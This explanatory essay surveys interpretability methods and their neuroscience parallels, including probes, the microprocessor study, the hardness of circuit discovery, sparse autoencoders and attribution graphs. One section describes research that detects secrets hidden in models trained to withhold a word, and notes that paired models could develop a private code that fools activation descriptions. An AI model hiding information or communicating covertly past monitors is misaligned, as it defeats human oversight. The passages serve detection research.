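Experiments usually estimate P(activity | process), the probability of activity given the process, by having people do something that requires language and checking whether the region responds. The reverse inference, from activity to process, requires P(process | activity), which also depends on how often the region responds when people aren't using language.

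Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) applied the rule to 3,222 comparisons in a database of brain-imaging experiments. Broca's area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the other 2,353 (8.5%), so activity there was about 2.3 times as likely when a comparison involved language. If a researcher starts with a 50% probability that a comparison involves language, activity in Broca's area raises it to 69%. Poldrack concluded that reverse inference isn't logically valid but can provide some evidence.

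The probability that the person was processing language depends partly on the researcher's estimate before the scan, and *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* stresses that this starting estimate depends on the task. If the researcher gives language a 10% chance beforehand, the same activity raises it only to 20%. If the person is reading a story and the researcher starts at 90%, the scan adds little because it raises the probability only to 95%.

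The figures also depend on how the database classifies experiments. A music experiment counts as "not language" even if the participants were silently singing the words, and this would make Broca's area look less selective than it is.

### Training curves

Researchers who train neural networks usually watch the *loss*, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs, averaged over many examples. This average is also a case of **v** = L**s**, with one sensor that weights every example equally.

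Suppose a network has to learn 1,000 equally common skills. Its loss on each skill is 1 until it masters that skill, then drops suddenly to 0. If it masters one skill every 100 steps, the average loss falls by 0.001 each time, which looks like a straight line on a chart. The curve would look the same if the network improved slowly and evenly on all 1,000 skills.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues produced something close to the first case in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They trained small networks on many separate puzzles, some much more common than others. For each puzzle, a network had to determine whether a particular set of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on a single puzzle typically stayed near the level of guessing and then dropped sharply, while the average over all puzzles fell smoothly. As real language models got larger, however, the loss dropped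 abruptly on some tokens and gradually on others.

A sudden jump in a skill can also be an artefact of how researchers score it, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. A score that counts only complete answers makes this steady progress look sudden. Researchers therefore need to split the average into skills and also use a score that gives credit for partial progress.

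Other measures of the whole network can reveal changes that the loss does not show. One is the *local learning coefficient*, which Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced in 2023. It describes how freely the weights can change without noticeably increasing the loss.

Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, and its loss is *w*². The best value of *w* is 0, and the loss stays within a limit of 0.01 as long as *w* is between −0.1 and 0.1. Making the limit 100 times stricter shrinks this range by a factor of 10, which is 100 to the power of 1/2, so the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴ instead, the range shrinks only by a factor of about 3.2, which is 100 to the power of 1/4, so the coefficient is 1/4. Both networks can reach a loss of 0, but the second has a flatter minimum. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, in the sense that its weights can be less precise.

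Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked this coefficient during training in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). They used its turning points and plateaus to divide the training of a small language model into five stages. The model learned which tokens tend to follow each other in the first stage and common short phrases in the second. Over the next two, it developed the attention heads that let it continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In other small transformers, trained to fit linear relationships, the coefficient fell in two later stages while the loss hardly changed. During one of those stages, many of the weights that rescale activations shrank to zero.

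Researchers can't identify such changes from the coefficient alone. Hoogland and colleagues had to examine the networks' behaviour and internals to find out what happened in each stage. Because the coefficient is a single number for millions of weights, two different changes could move it by the same amount or offset each other. For large networks, researchers also have to estimate it by random sampling, and the estimate depends on the sampling settings. Some of the same researchers later calculated it separately for single attention heads and kinds of text, which gives several measurements instead of one.

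### Probes

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network, but they often reduce the record to a weighted sum again so that they can interpret it. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a film review is positive, from the network's activations. A linear probe calculates

*y* = **w** · **h** + *b*

Here **h** is the activation vector, **w** is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds *b* to get *y*. If *y* is positive, the probe might predict a positive review. The shape of the head fixes the weights of a scalp electrode, but researchers train the weights of a probe on labelled examples to make its predictions as accurate as possible.

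Many activation vectors give the same *y*. With **w** = (2, 1) and *b* = −1, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, −4) all give 1. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, the activations can change in 4,095 independent directions without changing *y*. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions, so a probe for one property may also respond to others.

### Dead salmon

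In 2009, Bennett and colleagues showed that an analysis of MRI scans can find a signal where none exists. They put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then compared the scans taken with and without photographs. Sixteen of 8,064 voxels passed a threshold that noise alone should pass one time in 1,000. About eight voxels should therefore pass by chance, and noise that neighbouring voxels share makes clusters of false positives more likely. No voxels passed after Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number tested.

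People often cite the dead salmon study as proof that fMRI is unreliable. *Go Figure* (2025) objects that the study's narrower message was to correct for multiple comparisons. The original scans have been lost, so *Go Figure* repeats the demonstration with another dead fish.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) looks for the same kind of mistake in research on neural networks. The equivalent of a dead fish is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper feeds 300 sentences from film reviews into a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some patterns in its activations correlate with whether a review is positive, and a probe predicts this with some accuracy.

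The correlations are like the salmon's active voxels, and correcting for the number of patterns should remove them. The probe's accuracy, however, is real, because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. A review that contains "awful" still produces different activations from one that contains "superb", and the probe can learn the difference by itself from its labelled examples. Its accuracy is therefore evidence about film reviews and the probe, not about anything BERT has learned.

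*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a trained network and on randomised copies of it. This comparison eliminated some false discoveries made with probes and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. If a probe scores 85% on a trained network and 80% on random copies, only the five-point difference can be credited to training.

### Information that a network has but doesn't use

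Training may make a property easy to decode even though the network never uses it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four questions that people tend to merge when they use the word "representation": whether the activations carry information about the property, whether that information is useful for the task, whether it is in a format that later parts of the system could easily read, and whether those parts do read it. A successful linear probe shows that the activations carry the information and is good evidence that later parts could easily read it, but it doesn't show that they do.

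Network B is one of the two hand-made networks that detect whether their inputs differ. When the inputs differ, a probe on its two activations with weights (1, −1) gives 1 if the first input was 1, and −1 if the second input was 1. The network's output does not preserve this information, because it is the sum of the two activations, which is the same in both cases.

Hu and colleagues point to similar results in brains and language models. Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) could decode the category of an object from activity in many human visual areas, but only some of this activity predicted how people categorised the object. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that models encode properties of language that they don't need for the task they were trained on. To test directly whether a model uses a property, which decoding can't do, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties from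 a model's activations and measured how much its predictions worsened. The properties that probes decoded best weren't necessarily the ones whose removal worsened predictions most.

### Why simple features look more important

Analyses can also miss information that a network uses. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to report two properties of its input: an easy one, which was a weighted sum of the inputs, and a hard one, which was a complicated combination of them. The network reported both perfectly on new examples. In the last layer before the output, however, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one for about 5%.

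The final step can still use both properties, because it can multiply a weak signal by a large weight. If the easy property shifts one activation by 3 and the hard one shifts another by 1, a weight three times as large on the second activation gives both properties the same effect on the output. The easy property still produces nine times as much variance in the activations.

Many common methods nevertheless treat variation as a sign of importance. *Principal component analysis*, for example, finds the directions in which activations vary most. Applied to this network, it separated the activations clearly by the easy property but barely by the hard one. Another method compares networks by whether the same pairs of inputs produce similar activations in each. By this measure, a network trained on both properties closely resembled one trained only on the easy property, while networks trained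 only on the hard property didn't even resemble each other much.

Lampinen and colleagues identify two main causes. One is that networks tend to learn easy properties first, and what they learn first tends to account for more of the variation. Training a network on the hard property first narrowed the gap between the two. The other is that a complicated property can be computed in more ways, each producing a different pattern of activity, as in the two networks that detect differing inputs. The experiments used small networks and artificial data, but they report similar biases in transformers and image models.

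A linear probe trained on the hard property should find it, since the network's own last step does. The bias mostly affects researchers who explore the data without choosing a property to look for in advance. In the extreme case, variation in internal activity reveals almost nothing about the computation. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer do calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The computer's internal states look unrelated to the numbers it is calculating with.

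### Translating activations into sentences

A probe tests for one property that its designer chose in advance. Some researchers instead train a language model to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues feed one model's activations into a second model trained to answer questions about them. Researchers can then ask the second model what the activations represent, or whether the first model is withholding information, without building a new probe for each question.

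A fluent answer can be wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on models with known secrets. In one test, the models had been separately trained to hint at a secret word but never say it, and the second model had to name the word from their activations. Across four tests of this general kind, the best versions of the method matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals, and in three they beat every other method compared.

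Secrets matter because a description of a model's activations can be correct even if much of it doesn't come from those activations. Suppose the first model is processing a text about Marie Curie, and the second describes the first's activations as being about a physicist. The second model may have detected only the name and supplied the rest from its own training. Millicent Li and colleagues found in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) that a language model could do well on several existing tests when given only the original text and no activations. In further experiments, descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge rather than the described model's.

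A good test therefore uses information that is in neither the text nor the describing model's training data, such as a secret word or an invented fact. Success shows that the information came from the activations. But a model that can name a secret word when asked may still invent an answer to an open question, where there is no known answer to check it against.

Another possible check is to have a third model reconstruct the activation vector from the description alone. If it can, the description must contain much of the information in the vector. The words may still not mean what they appear to mean, because two models trained together could develop a private code in which, say, a mention of the weather stands for a negative number. And even an accurate description, like an accurate probe, may pick out information that the network never uses.

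## Why a complete low-level record does not yield the explanation

Scalp electrodes and brain scanners miss most of what individual neurons do, so many neuroscientists have hoped that complete recordings would let them explain how the brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this idea on a microprocessor, which researchers can record completely and engineers already understand.

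The machine was the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had removed the casing from several chips with acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes and worked out how the processor's 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation tracks the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

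Jonas and Kording ran three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) on the simulated chip and treated them as if they were three behaviours of an animal. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so each behaviour was ten seconds of a game starting up.

Engineers explain the chip as repeating a cycle in which it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. If an instruction is to add the numbers in two *registers*, which are small stores of eight bits each, the decoder switches on a unit that contains an adder. The adder is made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of this explanation they could recover with the standard methods of neuroscience.

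### What the methods found

The first analysis used an algorithm that groups transistors by their connections. It found several "types" in the part of the chip that contains three of the registers. One type stores bits in time with the chip's clock. Two others mostly turn 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s, and another controls when the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. The groups reflect real differences in wiring, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't reveal the cycle of instructions.

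Next, Jonas and Kording damaged the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on. They then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

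Someone who interpreted these results as they would interpret brain data might conclude that some of the 186 transistors are specialised for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this "grossly misleading", because each transistor is part of a simple, general circuit, such as an adder.

Suppose the damage makes an adder always carry a one out of the eights column. A game that adds 9 and 8 while starting up still gets 17, because that sum needs the carry anyway. A game that adds 1 and 2 gets 19 and may crash. If it does, the transistor looks essential to the second game and irrelevant to the first, although it has the same job in both. If the researchers tested a third game that crashed on the same sum, the transistor would no longer look specific to the second. The experiment shows that a particular game won't start without the transistor, but not what the transistor does.

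Neuroscientists also describe neurons by their *tuning curves*, which show how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of the world. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five examples they present is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuning reflects different stages of the game. For instance, if a game clears its memory while the screen is dark, any transistor that helps clear memory will seem tuned to darkness.

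A group of 64 transistors was far from independent, even though most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated. Logic circuits can easily produce this combination. For example, if two bits are random and a third is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, any two of the three bits are independent, but together they determine the remaining one.

Jonas and Kording then averaged the switching within patches of the chip, as an electrode sums the activity of nearby neurons. The averages looked like brain recordings. Different patches had different rhythms, and the strengths of the frequencies roughly followed a power law, although there is little reason to think the chip is near a critical state. The chip's rhythms are by-products of the computation, and an observer can learn little from them about how information flows.

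They also applied *Granger causality* to these averages. This method infers that one signal influences another if the first signal's past improves predictions of the second. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

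Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose engineers know. Two components followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. The chip depends on these signals for every program, so finding them reveals little about how it processes information.

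Jonas and Kording had access to every transistor, so missing data can't explain these failures. Engineers explain the same events by grouping them, treating eight bits in a register as one number and many register changes as one instruction. None of the methods looked for nested groups like these.

Jonas and Kording suggest that it would have helped if the chip had repeated a single operation, because damage to the adder would then have shown up as wrong sums. It would also have helped to know that processors contain adders, because researchers could then have searched for one. A good hypothesis is fairly easy to test on such a chip, but the methods didn't produce one.

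### A worm with a known wiring diagram

The closest biological equivalent to the chip is probably *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since 1986. But as Seol (2026) notes in *The Giant Hippocampus*, the diagram alone has never fully explained how the worm turns sensation into behaviour.

One reason is that a wiring diagram is less informative for a worm's nervous system than for a chip. All the transistors in the 6502 work in the same known way, so the wiring was enough to build a simulation. Neurons and synapses vary, and Jonas and Kording pointed out in 2017 that researchers couldn't yet reconstruct how each one responds to its inputs.

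In 2023, Randi, Sharma and colleagues added a map of how signals travel, made by using light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recording the responses of the others. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring, and some signals passed between neurons with no direct connection. Experiments with mutant worms suggested that chemicals released outside the synapses carried some of these signals. The map also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. But the map still doesn't explain what the neurons compute, just as a perfect list of which parts of the 6502 affect each other wouldn't reveal that the chip executes instructions.

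### Is the chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains, but see little reason to think their methods would work better on brains. The essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, by a neuroscientist, disagrees. Like Chirimuuta, the neuroscientist points out that a computer's layers are largely independent by design. Brains and trained networks instead develop through many small changes that depend on how well the whole system performs. The essay suggests that this ties their internal parts more closely to the task.

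This could explain why the same methods seem to find more in brains and trained networks. Neuroscientists have found neurons that respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and can erase specific memories in animals. Interpretability researchers have found units in language models that represent recognisable things, and can steer a model by changing the activity of those units.

The essay presents this explanation as a guess, and there is at least one alternative. The 6502 is a general-purpose processor released in 1975, six years before Donkey Kong. Everything specific to the game is in its program, so none of the chip's transistors were specific to it. A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a search for task-specific parts might succeed there.

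The original Pong arcade machine of 1972 helps separate the two explanations. It had no processor or program, and engineers built dedicated circuits for the ball, the paddles and the score. Damaging its parts one at a time would probably reveal a "ball circuit", even though the machine never learned anything.

A proper test would therefore vary both factors:

| | Built or trained for one task | Can run any program |
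|---|---|---|
| Designed by engineers | Pong machine | MOS 6502 |
| Learned gradually | Network trained to play one game | Network trained to carry out any program it receives |

Researchers could apply the same methods to all four systems and check the conclusions against what each part does. The methods should do better on the two learned systems if gradual learning makes the difference, and on the two systems with a single task if having the task built in does. It is hard to find out what the parts of the learned systems do without using the methods under test, so small networks that researchers can analyse by hand would be a good start. Counting units that look meaningful isn't enough, because the chip's tuning curves looked meaningful too.

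Large language models use the same weights for many tasks, so they may have components that, like the Donkey Kong transistors, seem specific to one task but are not. Li and Subramani's coarse circuits were not task-specific, but a researcher who had tested only one task could easily have mistaken them for specialised machinery.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Even when researchers know exactly what kind of circuit they want, finding it may take too long. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that understanding circuits is still computationally hard after many other obstacles are removed, and that accepting approximate answers doesn't help.

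Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many specific questions about circuits. One is called *bounded local sufficient circuit*:

- **Given:** a neural network, one input and a number *k*.
- **Question:** does the network contain a circuit of at most *k* neurons that, by itself, gives the same output for that input as the whole network?

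A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but finding one can be much harder. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the question is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. An NP-complete question is among the hardest in the class, because a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for all the others. Whether such a method exists is known as the P versus NP problem. Most computer scientists think none does, but nobody has proved it.

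The proof shows that a fast method for finding circuits would also solve a problem already known to be NP-complete. Suppose we want to know whether a group of 100 people includes ten who all know each other. We can build a network with four kinds of neuron:

- One input neuron, which we set to 1.
- A neuron for each person, which outputs 1 when the input is 1.
- A neuron for each pair of people who know each other, which outputs 1 only if both of their neurons do.
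- One output neuron, which outputs 1 if at least 45 pair neurons do, because ten people form 45 pairs.

If at least 45 pairs of people know each other, the whole network outputs 1. We then ask whether a circuit of at most 57 neurons does the same. It needs the input neuron, the output neuron and at least 45 pair neurons, which leaves at most ten neurons for people. Ten people include 45 pairs who know each other only if they all know each other, so the circuit exists only if there is such a group of ten. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten people from 100, and a fast method for finding circuits would avoid trying them all.

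A circuit that works for one input may fail on others. In the *global* version of the question, the circuit must match the network on every possible input. Even checking a proposed circuit is then hard, because a network with 100 binary inputs has about 10^30 possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that covers questions of the form "is there a circuit that works for every input?" Computer scientists believe this class is harder than NP.

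### Results that depend on unproven assumptions

NP-hardness results still stand, because P versus NP is open. Some other estimates of how long a search must take relied on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the stronger assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic later produced its own refutation.

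Lance Fortnow lists some of the affected results in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. One concerns finding a group of a given size whose members all know each other. If the hypothesis had been true, no method could have been much faster than checking every group of that size. Fortnow points out that such results may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. If a claim about how much computation it takes to find circuits relied on these results, it has lost that support too.

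The hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues rest on different assumptions: that P and NP differ, and that two complexity classes called FPT and W[1] differ. The second assumption matters when searching for small circuits in large networks. A network of a million neurons has more than 10^53 sets of ten neurons to try. A method that needed only 2^*k* steps per neuron to find a circuit of *k* neurons would take about a billion steps. If FPT and W[1] differ, no method whose number of steps per neuron depends only on the circuit's size can work for every network.

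The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes one reason to believe that FPT and W[1] differ, because the hypothesis implied that they do. But nobody has shown that the two classes are equal, and complexity theorists still assume they differ. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, November 2026) proved one problem W[1]-hard. For another result, it replaced the refuted hypothesis with a weaker condition: a much faster algorithm for the problem would also solve 3-SAT faster than the new OpenAI and Anthropic algorithms do.

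The refutation makes no practical difference to such searches. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Settling for a weaker guarantee

Worst-case hardness results like these rule out a fast method that works for every network, including strange ones made from lists of acquaintances. Circuits in trained networks may be easier to find, but researchers would need evidence of that.

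They can also look for something weaker, a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change it. Adolfi and colleagues show that such a circuit is easy to find. Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons gives the right output when complete and the wrong one when every neuron is off. A researcher can list the neurons in any order and switch off the first half. If the output is still right, switching off the remaining neurons in order must make it wrong at some point in the second half. If the output is already wrong, that point is in the first half. Each test halves the range, so about ten tests are enough to find a neuron whose removal changes the output. The rest of the circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons.

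*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares this guarantee with stricter ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 if neurons A and B are both active or if neuron C is active, and that a certain input activates all three. Each of these circuits then gives the right output:

| Circuit | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| A and C | Quasi-minimal: removing C changes the output, but A is unnecessary |
| A and B | Locally minimal: removing either neuron changes the output |
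| C | Cardinally minimal: no smaller circuit gives the same output |

A common-sense search removes neurons one at a time and puts back any that turn out to be needed. Removing C first leaves A and B, while removing A first leaves only C. The two circuits have no neurons in common, although both searches were done correctly. This may partly explain why the two search methods that Li and Subramani compared agreed on so few components for the same task.

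## Dividing a trained network's activity into features and grouping them

A search for circuits needs a list of candidate parts, and the obvious candidates in a neural network are its neurons. Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares explaining a network to reverse engineering a computer program. A reverse engineer has to divide the computer's memory into variables and work out what each one represents, and an interpretability researcher has to do the same with activation vectors. Neurons look like natural variables because each one applies its own nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with 0, which often makes it useful for a network to represent one property with one neuron.

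Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to unrelated things, such as cars and cats. You can't tell from such a neuron's activation alone which of them is in the input.

Researchers have to measure a neuron's importance separately from its selectivity, because even a neuron that responds to only one thing may not matter much. Morcos and colleagues (2018), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that a neuron's selectivity poorly predicted its importance for the task. For instance, a network with ten neurons that detect cats might lose hardly any accuracy when a researcher switches one off. But some selective neurons do matter, since Bau and colleagues (2020) changed the behaviour of networks by manipulating neurons with recognisable meanings.

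### Three features in two dimensions

One likely cause of polysemantic neurons is *superposition*. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network may have to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

Suppose a layer with two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, has to represent three features. It can give the features directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for feature 1, (−0.5, 0.87) for feature 2 and (−0.5, −0.87) for feature 3. The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the active features. A later layer reads the strength of a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results.

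| Active features | Activation vector | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the readings of −0.5 for the other two are *interference*. A later neuron can remove this interference by treating negative readings as 0. When features 1 and 2 are both active, interference halves their readings, and when all three are active, they cancel and all three readings are 0.

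The arrangement therefore works well only if features are seldom active together. If each of three features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more are active in about 5% of the cases where any is. If each is active half the time, that share rises to 57%.

Both neurons in this layer are polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second to features 2 and 3. Whittington and Dorrell's argument that saving energy favours one quantity per neuron doesn't apply here, because there are more quantities than neurons.

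### Sparse autoencoders

Recovering the features from the activations is another inverse problem. The three directions add up to zero, so raising the strength of every feature by the same amount doesn't change the activation vector. For example, the vector (0.5, 0.87) could come from strengths of (1, 1, 0), (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) or (2, 2, 1). Researchers usually choose among such solutions by assuming that few features are active at once.

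A *sparse autoencoder* has this assumption built in. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector **h** as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, describe it with two equations, which in slightly simpler notation are

**z** = σ(*E* **h** + **b**)

**ĥ** = *D* **z** + **c**

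The *encoder*, *E*, and the constants **b** turn the activations into a list of feature strengths, **z**. The function σ prevents negative strengths and sets most of the strengths to 0. Each column of the *decoder*, *D*, is the direction of one feature. The second equation adds up these directions, weighted by their strengths, plus a constant vector **c**. The result, **ĥ**, should be close to the original **h**. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, **b** and **c** to minimise

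loss = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + α *S*(**z**)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. *S* is a penalty for using too many features, often the sum of their strengths, and α sets the penalty's weight. In the example, all three solutions reconstruct the vector exactly, but their strengths add up to 2, 3.5 and 5, so the loss is lowest for (1, 1, 0). A *TopK* autoencoder instead keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to 0, so it doesn't need a penalty.

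In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues applied TopK autoencoders to one layer of the language model GPT-2. Each autoencoder's dictionary had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time.

### Why the features are not unique units

The features in a dictionary often look meaningful, but they depend on how researchers set up the autoencoder. A larger dictionary has room for narrower features, so a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary may have several in a larger one. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature active on all of them. The features also became less general as the dictionary grew.

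A narrow feature can also replace a broad one in some cases where both apply, which researchers call *feature absorption*. Suppose the activation vector for New York is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "US city" and one for "New York". Two features, one for each direction, can reconstruct the vector exactly with a strength of 1 each. A single New York feature that points halfway between the two directions can also reconstruct it exactly, with a strength of 1.41. The single feature has the lower penalty, so training can produce a "US city" feature that is inactive for New York. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

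Gerasimov and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who showed that features vary with the size of the dictionary and that features from different dictionaries can be merged. Leask and colleagues argued that such features are not *canonical* units, meaning they are not the one correct list of a network's parts.

The features also depend on the random numbers that training starts from. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose (2025) that two autoencoders trained on the same data from Llama-3-8B shared only 30% of their features.

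Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in this way. They counted two features as the same if their directions were within about 46 degrees of each other. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared almost every time, while a smaller group almost never did. Removing a set of these unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also responded more often to word fragments and punctuation.

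Features that don't reappear individually in other runs may still describe the same space together. One hiker can give a position as distances north and east, and another as distances north-east and north-west. They share no axis, but both can describe every point on the map. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from one run span a *subspace*, or set of combined directions, that closely matches the subspace from other runs. The runs seem to divide the same region of activation space into different features.

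This match is less striking because the unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and even two random subspaces of that size would overlap a lot. But Gerasimov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders again recovered the right subspace without recovering the individual features.

Some features that rarely reappear look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In five models, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 failed to reappear in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

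They traced this to a few enormous activations, which put most of the variation in these models along a single direction. Suppose the part of the activation vector along that direction is (12, 0, 0). One feature in that direction can reconstruct it with a strength of 12. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) can also reconstruct it, each with a strength of 10, because their second components cancel. Another run might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Removing one feature from a pair undoes the cancellation and leaves a large error in an unrelated direction, which makes the feature seem important.

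A TopK autoencoder doesn't penalise strength, so its training doesn't favour the single feature over a pair. Delisle and Tan added a penalty on total strength, which would be 12 for the single feature and 20 for a pair. With this penalty, the share of GPT-2's top 50 features that reappeared rose from 6% to 95%. Removing the dominant direction before training had a similar effect in all the affected models. Even then, only 44% to 68% of features reappeared across whole dictionaries. The features that caused the problem make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so the result is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features usually matter less.

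The dominant direction also makes autoencoders look more accurate than they are. In the model Qwen-2.5-7B, they reproduced 99.96% of the variation in the activations but did not reproduce a third of the variation outside that direction.

### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features doesn't explain how a model arrives at an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that the state is Texas. To find out whether the model also does this, the researchers drew an *attribution graph*, which shows how the active features affect one another and the output. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method in a companion paper.

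The first step is to build a *replacement model*. In each layer of a transformer, a block of neurons follows the attention step and processes the information at each position in the text. The replacement model keeps the attention but replaces these neurons with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once, but it predicts each block's output from its input. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

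The replacement model only approximates the original. In tests on a smaller model, using prompts that excluded the easiest cases, it predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. Researchers therefore correct it separately for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and add *error nodes*, which supply the difference between each block's real output and the transcoder's version. The corrected model always gives the same output as the original, but only because the error nodes contain everything the features miss.

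The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest outputs. The weight of the edge from a feature *s* to a feature *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*(*s*) is the activation of *s* and *w*(*s* → *t*) is the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, the edge has a weight of 3. If the only other edges into "say Austin" are 2 from a "say a capital" feature and −1 from an error node, its total input is 4.

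Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is *pruning*. An algorithm ignores the signs of the weights and calculates each edge's share of the total input to its target. The "Texas" edge accounts for 3 of the 6 units going into "say Austin", or half. If "say Austin" accounts for 60% of the input to the output "Austin", "Texas" has an influence of 30% along this path. The algorithm adds up each node's influence along all paths and keeps the most influential nodes. With the usual settings, this removes about nine nodes in ten and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

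In the pruned graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote "say a capital" features. Both paths lead to "say Austin", and a shortcut also reaches it without going through "Texas".

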